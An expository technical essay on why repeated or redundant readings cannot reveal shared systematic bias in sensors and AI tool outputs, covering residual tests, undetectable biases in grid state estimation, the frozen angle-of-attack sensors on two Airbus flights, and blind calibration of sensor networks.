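# Detecting Systematic Bias in AI Sensors and Tools Without Ground Truth

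## What systematic bias is and why repeated readings do not reveal it

Systematic bias is an error that repeats in the same way every time an instrument takes a reading, as when a kitchen scale adds 50 grams to everything or a clock runs five minutes fast. Random error varies around zero from one reading to the next, so averaging repeated readings shrinks it but leaves systematic bias unchanged. People usually find systematic bias by comparing the instrument with something they already trust. An AI system that takes its inputs from sensors and software tools may have no trusted reference, in which case it can only compare their outputs with one another.

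Suppose an AI system uses three wall thermometers to keep a cold store, a refrigerated room for food, at 4 °C. The thermometers show 4.02, 3.97 and 4.05 °C and never differ by more than 0.1 degree, so the system does not adjust the compressor. But the air is at 2 °C. All three thermometers read 2 degrees high, perhaps because the factory set the whole batch against one faulty reference or because the same faulty line of code converts all three signals. An error that several sources share through a common design, location, fault or (for AI models) training data is called a common-cause error. At a set point of 4 °C, the thermometers' shared error mostly wastes electricity. At a set point of 1 °C, the air would be at −1 °C, and water in the room would freeze while every thermometer showed a temperature above freezing.

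### The measurement model

Write x for the true temperature and y for the reading. The simplest useful model is

y = g x + b + e

where g is the gain (how many degrees the reading moves when the true temperature moves by one), b is the offset (a fixed amount added to every reading) and e is the random error, which differs each time and is zero on average. A perfect thermometer would have g = 1, b = 0 and no e at all. The thermometers in the cold store have g = 1, b = 2 and a random error with a standard deviation σ, its typical size, of about 0.05 degree.

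Suppose the system takes n readings from one thermometer while the temperature stays put, and averages them:

(y₁ + … + yₙ)/n = g x + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n

Averaging n readings leaves the terms g x and b unchanged, because they are the same in every reading, but it shrinks the last term. If the random errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum has variance nσ², the average has variance σ²/n, and the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n. Averaging a hundred readings reduces a standard deviation of 0.05 degree to 0.005, and averaging ten thousand reduces it to 0.0005.

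Averaging more readings barely reduces the total error. The expected squared error of the average is ((g − 1)x + b)² + σ²/n, which in the cold store is 4.0025 for a single reading and 4.00000025 for ten thousand. The typical error falls only from 2.0006 to 2.0000 degrees, but the apparent certainty increases a great deal. With ten thousand readings, a 95 per cent interval computed from the scatter alone extends about a thousandth of a degree either side of 4 °C, while the true temperature is about two thousand times that far away. A system that bases its confidence on the scatter of its readings will therefore assign more confidence to the wrong value as it collects more data.

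A worked example from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, applies the same arithmetic to end gauges, which are blocks used as standards of length. Repeated comparisons of two gauges have a standard deviation of 13 nanometres, so the mean of five comparisons has a standard uncertainty of 5.8 nanometres. The comparator, the instrument that compares the gauges, also has systematic errors, and the figure for these on its calibration certificate corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 6.7 nanometres. Five hundred comparisons would reduce the 5.8 to about 0.6 but leave the 6.7 unchanged. The laboratory could not have got the 6.7 from the repeated comparisons and knows it only because someone had already calibrated the comparator.

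The square-root rule assumes that random errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which approaches ρσ² as n grows. The shared part of the error then acts as an offset for as long as the readings share it. When readings from several thermometers are averaged, their offsets partly cancel if each is independent of the others and as likely to be negative as positive. Thermometers from different makers may come close to meeting those conditions. If three thermometers share an offset of 2 degrees, their average is still 2 degrees too high.

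### Precision, accuracy and the missing target

Metrology, the science of measurement, takes its standard terms from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). JCGM (2012) defines precision as the closeness of repeated readings to one another, and accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to the true value. It defines trueness as the closeness of the average of infinitely many readings to a reference value, which is what remains to be judged once averaging has removed e. The cold store's readings have excellent precision but poor trueness, because their average is 2 degrees off.

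Teller, in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, uses the customary picture of arrows shot at a target. Accurate arrows land near the bull's-eye, precise ones land near each other, and a tight cluster can be far from the centre. The system in the cold store can tell that its readings cluster tightly, but not how far they are from the true value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the general problem. If nobody has direct access to true values, people can estimate accuracy only by comparing inaccurate measurements with each other, and it is unclear why convergence among them should indicate truth, since averaging would not remove a

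 bias they share.

JCGM defines systematic error as the part of the error that stays constant over repeated measurements or "varies in a predictable manner". It can be known or unknown. Outside metrology, "bias" usually means this error itself, but JCGM reserves the word for an *estimate* of it. An instrument's bias is then the average of its repeated readings minus a reference value, which the cold store lacks.

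Teller, a philosopher of science, argues that a phrase such as "the temperature of the water in this glass" does not pick out one exact number, because the water is not equally warm throughout, the boundary of the object is vague, and the theories that define temperature are idealised. He is probably right about the tenth decimal place, and "the temperature of the cold store" is no better defined. One response would be to drop true values altogether. But the air near the door and the air at the back might differ by a few tenths of a degree, and an error of 2 degrees is large under any reasonable definition of the store's temperature.

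Another response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, redefines accuracy as the closeness of agreement among the values that one could reasonably attribute to the quantity, given the evidence and background knowledge. If the system's background knowledge includes the maker's guarantee that these thermometers are accurate only to within 3 degrees, it should report 4 °C give or take 3, whatever the scatter in the readings. This wider range contains the true temperature but doesn't show where in the range it lies, and a bias that nobody had thought of would not have widened the range.

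### Offsets, scale errors and drift

Quite different faults can produce the same 2-degree bias at one temperature. The table shows the readings, without random error, of three imaginary thermometers that agree at 2 °C.

| True temperature | Offset only (g = 1, b = 2) | Scale error and offset (g = 1.1, b = 1.8) | 2 degrees high between 1 and 5 °C, correct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 °C | −18 °C | −20.2 °C | −20 °C |
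| 2 °C | 4 °C | 4 °C | 4 °C |
| 20 °C | 22 °C | 23.8 °C | 20 °C |

Subtracting 2 degrees corrects an offset at every temperature, but it corrects a scale error at only one. It would introduce errors into most of the last thermometer's correct readings. The linear model does not cover that thermometer, whose bias depends on the input, so the fixed b must be replaced by a function b(x). JCGM allows for this, noting that the sensitivity of a measuring system, its gain, can depend on the value of the quantity being measured.

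Even the split between gain and offset depends partly on convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In kelvins, whose zero is absolute, the middle thermometer's gain is still 1.1, but its offset changes from 1.8 to about −25.5.

Bias can also change with time. Drift is a gradual or stepwise change in the readings that comes from the instrument, and JCGM's definition excludes changes in the quantity measured or in any recognised outside influence. If the readings in the cold store rise from 4.0 to 4.5 over a month, either the room has warmed by half a degree or the thermometers have drifted by that much, and one thermometer's record can't show which. If only one thermometer drifts, its readings diverge from those of the other two. But if all three drift together, their readings still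 agree, and any correction that was right in the first week is wrong by the fourth. In *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error*, Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss (2025) propose an error model for hospital laboratories that separates bias that stays constant from bias that changes.

### Tool outputs as measurements

A tool output is anything a tool returns to an AI system, such as a calculator's result, a search summary, or another model's verdict on a piece of work. Metrologists have already broadened "measurement" to include some of these. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes measurement as an "experimental or computational process" that produces an estimate of the true value of a property, which may belong to a virtual object. Measurement in this sense also involves a comparison with a measurement standard at some stage and a statement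 of uncertainty with the result, but many tool outputs have neither.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcel Boumans argues that macroeconomic models can work as measuring instruments to the extent that they keep a stable relation between input and outcome and economists can test that relation against known facts. It seems fair to hold software tools to the same conditions.

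Suppose the calculator is in radian mode while the system assumes degrees. It returns −0.988 for the sine of 30 every time, when the right answer is 0.5. Here e is zero, so the whole error is systematic, and a thousand repeats give no more information than one. The error also depends on the input, since the sine of 0 is correct in either mode. A search summary can go wrong in a way more like the three thermometers. If it gives the wrong opening year for a bridge because dozens of web pages copied the year from a single page, ten more searches will return the same year.

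The idea of bias as an offset applies less well to verdicts, because a verdict has no unit. Suppose a model grades answers from 1 to 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in opinion surveys with such a scale, there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. An offset of "one point" then has no clear meaning, and neither does an average.

When verdicts are labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", error rates (the probability of each label given the true one) replace gain and offset, and majority voting over repeated runs replaces averaging. Voting reduces random variation but not systematic error, so it makes results worse on items the model usually misjudges. If a model misjudges an item 30 per cent of the time, independently on each run, the majority of eleven runs is wrong about 8 per cent of the time. If it misjudges the item 70 per cent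 of the time, the majority is wrong about 92 per cent of the time.

Errors in text answers may also depend on how the system worded the question. Wording is similar to what metrologists call an influence quantity, such as humidity or supply voltage, which shifts an instrument's readings. If q is the wording, the model becomes y = f(x, q) + e, where f need not be linear or even numerical. Sending the same prompt twenty times holds q fixed, so the error that comes from the wording repeats each time and looks like bias. Rewording the prompt each time turns some of that error into visible scatter.

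Whether an error is random or systematic therefore depends on what stays constant between readings. JCGM names the two extremes. Repeatability conditions keep the procedure, operator, instrument and place the same over a short period, while reproducibility conditions change the place, operator and instrument. An AI system that repeats a tool call works under repeatability conditions, which reveal the fewest errors.

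A tool can also give perfectly repeatable verdicts while measuring the wrong thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a good statistical fit makes a psychological questionnaire's scores repeatable but does not establish which attribute they measure. Similarly, a model that grades essays could give consistent scores that reflect length rather than quality.

### Calibration, reference checks and consistency checks

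Ground truth is the actual value of the thing measured, or a value trusted enough to stand in for it. In practice it is nearly always the stand-in. JCGM defines calibration as first establishing how an instrument's readings relate to values that measurement standards provide, then using that relation to turn later readings into results. For example, the middle thermometer in the table shows 1.8 in melting ice, at 0 °C, and 23.8 in a bath known to be at 20 °C. The slope between the two points gives g = (23.8 − 1.8)/20 = 1.1, the reading in ice gives b = 1.8, and a later reading of 4.0 in the cold store converts to (4.0 − 1.8)/1.1 = 2.0 °C. Two known temperatures are enough because the linear model has two unknowns. The thermometer in the last column would show exactly 0 and 20 in the same baths, so this calibration would find no error in it.

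Calibration reduces systematic error but doesn't eliminate it. The University of Tartu's *Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* gives the example of a pipette whose actual volume, determined by calibration, was 10.006 millilitres. Correcting for this cuts the uncertainty almost tenfold, but 0.0018 millilitres of uncertainty remain because of random error in the calibration itself. That random error becomes a systematic error in later measurements, because chemists apply the same correction each time. The reference values used in calibration also have errors, and they depend on a chain of earlier calibrations.

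A reference check compares an output with a value obtained by an independent, trusted method. Putting one of the cold-store thermometers in melting ice would be such a check, and a reading of 2 instead of 0 would expose the fault. A fourth thermometer from the same faulty batch would not help, because it would share the fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the apparent circularity of using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated, when the thermometer itself works by expansion. The remedy is to calibrate it against an instrument that works on a different principle, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer.

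A consistency check uses only the outputs and assumed relations among them. In the cold store, the assumption is that all three thermometers measure the same air. Subtracting one reading from another gives (x + 2 + e₁) − (x + 2 + e₂) = e₁ − e₂, so the true temperature and the shared 2-degree error both cancel. The check passes just as it would with three perfect thermometers, and a general proof shows that no other processing of the same readings under the same assumption can recover either quantity.

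The system has more than three numbers, however. It can run the compressor and watch how fast the readings fall, or compare them with the compressor's power consumption, and it may know some physics. Can it find the 2-degree bias this way, without an outside reference, meaning a value it trusts on other grounds? An outside reference can be hard to recognize. A tray of melting ice on a shelf beside the thermometers would count as one, because the knowledge that ice melts at 0 °C came from outside the room.

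## Redundant sensors, and the errors that no consistency check can see

The cold-store system cannot find its shared 2-degree bias by comparing its thermometers with one another. The same limit applies to any instrument and any test, and the argument for it does not depend on how the test works.

### When two explanations produce the same readings

A consistency check uses the sensors' readings to calculate whether to raise an alarm. Suppose that in case A the air is at 4 °C and the thermometers are correct, while in case B the air is at 2 °C and the thermometers all read 2 degrees high. Each reading is 4 plus a random error in both cases, so any set of readings is as probable in A as in B. If the check raises an alarm 1 per cent of the time in B, it must therefore also do so 1 per cent of the time in A, where every alarm is false. Making the check more sensitive increases both rates equally.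 Replacing it with a neural network trained on years of readings would not help, because the network's output still depends only on the readings.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of belief:

P(A | y) / P(B | y) = [P(y | A) / P(y | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first ratio on the right is 1, so the odds after seeing the readings equal the odds before. Suppose the system initially gives the shared bias a 1 per cent chance and considers 2 °C and 4 °C equally likely for the air. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of A and stay there even after ten thousand readings. If the system had reason to think 2 °C five times as likely as 4 °C, the odds would be 99 to 5, but that reason would have to come from something other than the thermometers.

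Such an error is called undetectable because it leaves the result of every available consistency check unchanged. Whether an error is undetectable depends on the available outputs and relations, so adding the compressor and some physics might make some of these errors detectable.

With the compressor off, the room warms at a rate of roughly k(x_out − x), where x is the room temperature, x_out is the outside temperature, and k describes the insulation. If the system measures the outside air with a fourth thermometer from the faulty batch, the indoor and outdoor readings are both 2 degrees high. The equation uses only the difference between them, which is still correct, so the predicted warming matches the observed warming and the bias stays hidden.

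Suppose instead that a weather service supplies an accurate outside temperature of 20 °C, and that k is 0.01 per minute. When the room is at 2 °C, it warms by 0.18 °C a minute, but the thermometers read 4 °C, so the system predicts 0.16 °C a minute. A system that wasn't given k could match the observed rate by setting k to 0.01125. But when the room reached 10 °C and the thermometers read 12 °C, that system would predict 0.09 °C a minute, while the true rate would be 0.10 °C. Measuring the rate at two temperatures can therefore expose the bias even when k is unknown, but only because the weather service supplies an outside reference.

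The compressor's power consumption does contain some information about absolute temperature. An ideal refrigerator needs power Q(T_out − T)/T to remove heat at a rate Q, with temperatures in kelvins. If every thermometer reads 2 degrees high, the difference T_out − T is still correct, but the T in the denominator is too large by 2 parts in 275, so the predicted power is about 0.7 per cent too low. The bias is therefore detectable in principle, but detecting it would require values for the heat flow and the compressor's efficiency accurate to better than 1 per cent, which few cold stores have.

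### Residuals in the linear case

For linear relations, a short calculation picks out exactly which biases are undetectable. Let y be a list of m readings, x a list of n unknown quantities, and H a table of known numbers, with m rows and n columns, that gives the dependence of each reading on each unknown. Then

y = Hx + b + e

where b now lists the bias of each sensor and e the random errors. Assume that m is larger than n and that the readings would determine x uniquely if there were no errors. If the random errors are independent and of equal size, the usual estimate of x is the least-squares one, x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀy, which makes the fitted readings Hx̂ as close as possible to the actual ones. Write P for H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ, so that the fitted readings are Py. The residual, the part of the readings that the assumed relations cannot explain, is

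r = y − Hx̂ = (I − P)y

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out shows that PH = H, so (I − P)H = 0 and the true state disappears:

r = (I − P)(b + e)

Suppose that b = Hc for some list of numbers c. Then (I − P)b is also zero, so the residual is (I − P)e, the same as with unbiased sensors, but the estimate x̂ shifts by c. No other test of the readings can detect this bias either, because the readings are H(x + c) + e, which is what unbiased sensors would produce if the true state were x + c.

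A bias that does not have the form Hc always changes the residual. The undetectable biases therefore form a set with n dimensions, one for each unknown quantity, and the readings provide m − n independent checks. Adding another sensor of the same quantities adds a check, but the undetectable set still has n dimensions. Shrinking that set requires an assumption about b. If the system knows that one of its three thermometers has no bias, it can rule out an offset shared by all three and find the bias of the other two by comparing them with that thermometer.

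Much of the published work on this algebra concerns attacks on electricity grids, where operators estimate voltages across the network from many meters and use residuals to reject bad data. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) describes an attacker who adds a = Hc to the meter readings, which shifts the operator's estimate by any chosen c without changing the residual. Thermometers from one bad batch produce a suitable a by accident, without anyone having to work it out.

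Real power grids and many tools are nonlinear. If the readings are h(x) + b + e for some nonlinear function h, the undetectable biases are those for which h(x) + b = h(x′) for another possible state x′. Whether a bias is detectable can therefore depend on the true state x. Suppose one tool measures the side of a square plate and another measures its area. If the side is 3 metres, errors of +1 metre and +7 square metres give readings of 4 and 16, which are consistent. If the side is 10 metres, the same errors give 11 and 107, which are inconsistent because 11 squared is 121.

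Xiao and Weng (2026) study this case for alternating-current grids in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. They show that residual tests may fail to distinguish manipulated readings from normal ones when the manipulated readings stay on the measurement manifold, the set of readings that satisfy the physical relations. They find that this limit comes from the manifold itself and does not depend on how much the attacker knows about the grid. It should therefore apply equally to unintentional faults. Xiao and Weng recommend defences that go beyond consistency among measurements.

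### Three sensors and a majority vote

When three sensors measure one quantity, H is a column of three ones, the estimate x̂ is the average of the readings, and the residual contains each reading's difference from that average. The table leaves out random error.

| Bias in sensors 1, 2 and 3 | Error in the average | Residual | Sensor rejected by a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | +1 | (−1, −1, 2) | Sensor 3, correctly |
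| (3, 3, 3) | +3 | (0, 0, 0) | None |
| (3, 3, 0) | +2 | (1, 1, −2) | Sensor 3, the only good one |
| (0, 0, −3) | −1 | (1, 1, −2) | Sensor 3, correctly |

The last two rows have the same residual because their biases differ by (3, 3, 3), which is undetectable. In the cold store, readings of 5, 5 and 2 °C could mean that the air is at 2 °C and two thermometers read 3 degrees high, or that it is at 5 °C and one reads 3 degrees low. A majority vote always favors the second explanation. When the first is true, the vote discards the only accurate reading, and the average goes from 2 degrees too high to 3 degrees too high. The two remaining thermometers agree exactly, so later checks pass.

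Whether the majority vote is reasonable depends on the prior odds, which the readings cannot change. If each thermometer goes wrong with probability 1 in 1,000, independently of the others, the chance that two particular thermometers are both wrong is 1 in a million, and the chance that they are wrong by the same amount is even lower. A single fault is then at least a thousand times as likely as two matching faults. But if a careless installation makes sensors 1 and 2 fail together with probability 1 in 2,000, the odds fall to 2 to 1. Majority voting assumes that sensors seldom fail together. That assumption would be hard to defend for an AI system that queries three search tools, two of which draw on the same web pages.

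### How large a bias has to be

Random error keeps residuals from being exactly zero, so a practical test needs a threshold. The standard test, which *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018) describes for grid meters, compares the sum of the squared residuals with a threshold. If there is no bias and the random errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that sum divided by σ² follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. The operator chooses a tolerable rate of false alarms and reads the threshold from the distribution.

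Three thermometers measuring one temperature leave two degrees of freedom. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the alarm goes off when the sum of the squared residuals exceeds 9.21σ², or 0.023 if σ is 0.05 degree.

A bias of size β in one thermometer leaves a residual of (−β/3, −β/3, 2β/3), whose squares add up to 2β²/3. Dividing by σ² gives the non-centrality parameter, λ = 2β²/(3σ²), which measures how far the bias pushes the test result above its normal range. For the test to raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time at this threshold, λ has to be about 13.9, so β has to be about 4.6σ, or 0.23 degree. Engineers call this the minimal detectable bias. If the system averages a hundred readings from each thermometer before comparing them, σ falls to 0.005 degree and the minimal detectable bias to 0.023 degree. If all three thermometers share the same bias, λ is zero however large the bias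 is.

The minimal detectable bias depends on the detection method. *Satellite Autonomous Clock Fault Monitoring with Inter-Satellite Ranges Using Euclidean Distance Matrices* (2025) compares the minimal detectable biases of three methods that satellites can use to find faulty clocks by measuring their distances from one another, all at the same 80 per cent detection rate. Data snooping, a long-established surveying method that tests individual measurements for outliers, has the smallest. The new method uses tables of squared distances, and its minimal detectable bias varies with each satellite's position relative to the others. The third method is a reference check that compares the satellites' measurements with their ephemerides, which are predicted orbits, so its sensitivity depends largely on the accuracy of those predictions.

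Shared biases are rarely identical in practice. Suppose the three thermometers read 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 degrees high. The residual is (0, 0.1, −0.1), and with single readings the test raises an alarm about half the time. But the alarm reflects only the discrepancy of a tenth of a degree, not the shared error of 2 degrees. If a technician then adjusts all three thermometers to their average, they will agree but still read 2 degrees high.

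A pass also changes the probability of each kind of fault differently. Suppose the system initially gives a 5 per cent chance to a fault in one thermometer, which the test would catch 80 per cent of the time, and a 1 per cent chance to an exactly shared fault. After a pass, the chance of a fault in one thermometer falls to about 1.05 per cent. The chance of a shared fault rises slightly, to 1.04 per cent, because a fault in one thermometer is now less likely. A system that treats a pass as evidence against bias in general would wrongly lower the chance of a shared fault.

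### Noticing a fault and locating it

Comparing two thermometers can show that something is wrong, but not which one is at fault. With the same σ, false-alarm rate and detection rate as before, the minimal detectable bias is 0.24 degree with two thermometers and 0.23 with three. The third thermometer hardly improves detection and mainly helps by letting the system locate a single fault.

In general, if random error is negligible, s + 1 sensors of one quantity are enough to detect up to s faults of any kind, because at least one good sensor remains to disagree with the bad ones. Locating the faults takes 2s + 1 sensors. With only 2s, half could read 2 °C and half 5 °C, and either half could be the faulty one, since both explanations involve s faults. With one more sensor, at least s + 1 are good and agree on the true value, while at most s can agree on any other value. This guarantee holds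 only if no more than s sensors fail. Three sensors can locate one fault, but when two fail together, as in the third row of the table, majority rule identifies the good sensor as the faulty one.

When sensors measure different things, their number is a poor guide to how many faults they can detect or locate. Suppose electricity meter 1 measures room 1, meter 2 measures room 2 and meter 3 measures the total. Three readings of two unknowns allow only one check, which is whether the total equals the sum. If the total exceeds the sum, leaving a residual of 3 units, meter 3 may be reading high or either of the others may be reading low, and the residual is the same in all three cases. A better guide is d, the smallest number of sensors that could go wrong together without leaving any residual. The system can always detect up to d − 1 faults and always locate up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down. For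 three thermometers in one room, d is 3. For the electricity meters it is 2, because errors in meters 1 and 3 can cancel, so the meters can detect one fault but can't locate it.

A mismatch can still be useful when its cause is uncertain. If an inspector has already vouched for meter 2, the fault must be in meter 1 or meter 3. Either way, the reading for room 2 is correct, so the system can keep using it while withholding a figure for room 1.

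*When to Trust the BIM* (2026) applies this idea to a robot that navigates a building using a laser scanner, motion sensors and a building information model (BIM), a digital plan of the building. When the scan and the plan disagree, the robot's position estimate may be off, or the builders may have put a wall or a whole room somewhere other than where the plan shows it. If several explanations remain possible, the method corrects the robot's position only in the directions on which they agree. Whether the robot can tell the explanations apart depends on which parts of the building it has already seen.

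The paper also separates the minimal detectable bias from the minimal *identifiable* bias, the size at which a system can tell one fault from another. For two thermometers, the minimal detectable bias is 0.24 degrees, but there is no minimal identifiable bias, because even a 50-degree difference would not show which one was wrong. A robot that always names a fault will sometimes name the wrong one, so the paper allows methods to abstain and compares how often they name the wrong fault when they answer equally often. This seems fairer than comparing accuracy alone, since a method could otherwise avoid errors by answering less often.

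### Biases that begin during operation

Each check so far has used readings from a single moment. An AI system usually also has a history, which can reveal some biases that those readings can't.

Suppose the thermometers in the cold store are correct until noon, when a fault in their shared power supply adds 2 degrees to all three. They still agree with one another, but a closed room full of food does not warm by 2 degrees in a minute, so a system that predicts each reading from the previous ones will detect the jump. Engineers often use a Kalman filter for this, which repeatedly predicts the next state, compares the prediction with the new reading and moves its estimate part of the way towards that reading. They call the difference between reading and prediction the innovation. *Distributed Dynamic State-Input Estimation for Power Networks of Microgrids* (2021) explains that residuals from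 one moment reflect only the relations among measurements at that moment, and argues that innovations are therefore better at detecting attacks.

The evidence fades quickly, however. Suppose a simple filter expects the temperature to stay the same and moves halfway towards each new reading. When the 2-degree bias begins, the innovation is 2. The estimate then moves up by 1, so the next innovation is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. After ten steps it is about 0.002, far below the random error, so the innovations no longer show that the filter is tracking the wrong temperature. The system can catch the bias only during the first few steps, unless it keeps the old readings and goes back to them.

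A bias that was present when the system was switched on produces no jump to detect. As with a single reading, a sequence of biases is undetectable if adding it to one possible history of the room's temperature produces another possible history. If the only constraint is that temperatures change slowly, a constant bias of 2 degrees meets this condition, but a bias that suddenly appears at noon does not.

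Slow drift is harder to detect than a jump. A drift of half a degree over a month is about 0.00001 degree a minute, and with one reading a minute the simple filter's innovations would settle at about twice that, thousands of times smaller than the random error. The system could easily find the half-degree by comparing this week's average with last month's. But real warming would look the same, and slow warming is much more believable than a jump. Even the jump at noon is suspicious only because the system assumes that nobody has just brought in hot food.

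A stuck sensor can begin to fail without a jump in its reading. The reading is correct when the sensor sticks and becomes wrong as the true value moves away from it. If two sensors stick at the same time, they can form a wrong majority even though neither has changed suddenly or disagreed with the other.

### Frozen sensors on two Airbus flights

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) published its final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage*, in 2010. Albright, who writes about aviation safety, reproduces many of its findings, and the Flight Safety Foundation gives a detailed summary.

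The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on the fuselage that line up with the airflow and measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The flight-control computers normally use the measurements to stop a pilot from reaching that angle.

Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without protecting the sensors, and water got inside sensors 1 and 2. The water froze during the cruise, and both sensors' vanes stopped moving within about two minutes of each other. According to the findings Albright reproduces, they stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal angles for cruising. (The Flight Safety Foundation gives 3.7 for the second.) The monitoring system gave no warning, and the investigators noted that the vanes had stuck at nearly the same time and at almost the same angle.

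About 40 minutes later, during a check flight at the end of a lease, the crew deliberately slowed the aircraft to check that the protections worked. They were at roughly 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual put this check at 14,000. As the aircraft slowed, its true angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors still gave cruise readings, so the protections never activated. The crew waited for them until the aircraft was about to stall, and then lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

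The investigators concluded that sensor 3 was working when the first stall warning sounded, and the Flight Safety Foundation attributes the warning to it. A few seconds later, violent rolling made the airspeed measurements diverge, and the flight-control system treated this as a failure of all three air data computers, the units that process the sensors' signals. The system rejected the computers because of airspeed, not because of a vote on angle of attack, and neither Albright nor the Flight Safety Foundation describes an earlier vote against sensor 3. The case is good evidence that two sensors can fail together and agree, but it is not a documented example of a good sensor being outvoted.

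A different kind of consistency check did detect the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight partly from the angle of attack, because a wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight at a lower speed. Another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two results differed, and a cockpit display showed the message CHECK GW (gross weight), but the crew did not notice it. This comparison could expose a fault shared by sensors 1 and 2 because the figures for take-off weight and fuel did not depend on those sensors. But the message referred only to the weight, so a pilot who read it might have suspected a mistyped take-off weight before suspecting a frozen vane.

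On another aircraft, two faulty sensors did outvote a good one. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German air accident investigation bureau, describes an Airbus A321 that took off from Bilbao in November 2014 with 109 people on board. Eight minutes after take-off, sensors 1 and 2 froze, and the computers' value for the angle of attack stayed at about 4.5 degrees. As the aircraft gained speed, the angle at which the protection activates fell to 4.2 degrees. Because the frozen value was now above that limit, the computers pushed the nose down, and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute while the co-pilot pulled back on his stick. During the descent, the computers rejected the unit connected to sensor 3 because its value differed too much from the other two.

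BFU also explains the rule, which it got from the manufacturer. The computers average the three angles and reject any unit whose value is too far from the average. If neither unit 1 nor unit 2 is rejected, later calculations use only those two. Suppose the frozen sensors both gave 4.5 degrees while the true angle was 1.5. The average would be 3.5, with the frozen sensors 1 degree above it and the good one 2 degrees below, which is the pattern (1, 1, −2) from the table. When two of three sensors agree on a wrong value, the good one is always twice as far from the average as either of them, so it always crosses the threshold first. If the A320 in 2008 followed the same rule, rejecting sensor 3 would have made little difference to the protections, because they would have relied on sensors 1 and 2 anyway.

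The crew of the A321 recovered because technicians on the ground had more information than the vote used. The crew first turned off unit 3, which changed nothing. The technicians, who had received all three angles in an automatic message, then suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew turned off unit 2, the computers switched to a mode without this protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. It landed safely about two hours after take-off.

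In December 2014, Airbus told operators to turn off two of the three units if the same thing happened. The US Department of Transportation later required operators to replace certain sensors, which addresses the shared cause directly. On the larger A330, Airbus had already changed the software after a separate investigation by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). ATSB's *Angle of attack processing algorithm* records that the new version compares the three angles and also monitors each sensor's behaviour separately. Monitoring each sensor separately could in principle catch two vanes that freeze together, if the check expected the angle to change whenever the aircraft's speed did. However, a working vane also hardly moves during a long, steady cruise.

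## Calibrating a sensor network from its own readings

The checks described so far raise an alarm or reject a sensor. A system with many sensors and a long record of readings can sometimes also estimate each sensor's gain and offset and correct for them. Blind calibration means doing this from routine readings, without known inputs or a trusted sensor.

Self-calibration is needed mainly for cheap sensors. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (Barcelo-Ordinas, Doudou and colleagues, 2019) describes devices that manufacturers sell with only generic calibration values. Cities install them on traffic lights and lamp-posts, where technicians may have to stop the traffic to reach them. According to one data sheet, the gain of an electrochemical sensor can drift by up to 5 per cent a year. Even a careful calibration may not hold after a sensor is moved, because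 sunlight, humidity and wind affect how, for example, a temperature sensor responds.

### Signals confined to a known subspace

In 2007, Laura Balzano and Robert Nowak proposed a blind calibration method that later work often starts from. Mishra (2023), in *A Propagation-model Empowered Solution for Blind-Calibration of Sensors*, counts it among the few important contributions to the subject. The method relies on neighbouring sensors measuring related things. If the temperature in a long room changes steadily from one end to the other, two numbers (the temperature at one end and the slope) determine the true values at any number of thermometers. The true values at n thermometers then always lie in a two-dimensional subspace of all possible combinations of n values. In general the subspace has r dimensions, and the user must know the subspace in advance.

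With random error left out, the measurement model y = gx + b can be turned round to give x = αy + β, where α = 1/g and β = −b/g are the corrections that a sensor needs. Let Q be the matrix that removes the part of a list of numbers lying in the subspace and keeps the rest. The true values have no part outside the subspace, so the right corrections satisfy

Q(Yα + β) = 0

for every snapshot, meaning every set of readings taken at one moment. Here α and β list the corrections for all n sensors, and Y is a table with the n readings on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that Yα multiplies each reading by its own correction.

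Because β is the same in every snapshot, subtracting the average over all snapshots, Ȳ, removes it:

Q(Y − Ȳ)α = 0

This is a set of linear equations in the gain corrections alone. After solving them, the system substitutes α into the averaged equation, Qβ = −QȲα, and solves for the offsets as far as that equation determines them.

Balzano and Nowak's theorem gives three conditions under which the equations determine the gains up to one common factor. There must be more sensors than dimensions (oversampling). The signals must vary enough for the snapshots to be independent of one another (randomness). The subspace must not line up with individual sensors or separate groups of them (incoherence). Under these conditions, r snapshots are enough if the offsets are zero. Unknown offsets require at least one more, because the snapshots' deviations from their average add up to zero, so the last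 deviation can be computed from the others.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose wrong gain corrections turn each true value xᵢ into dᵢxᵢ. These corrections pass only if the rescaled values lie in the subspace for every snapshot. Once r independent snapshots have passed, rescaling must keep every signal in the subspace inside it. Under incoherence, this happens only if all the dᵢ are equal. If half the thermometers were in another room with an unrelated temperature, the system could double the corrections in that room without breaking any relation, so each room would keep its own unknown factor.

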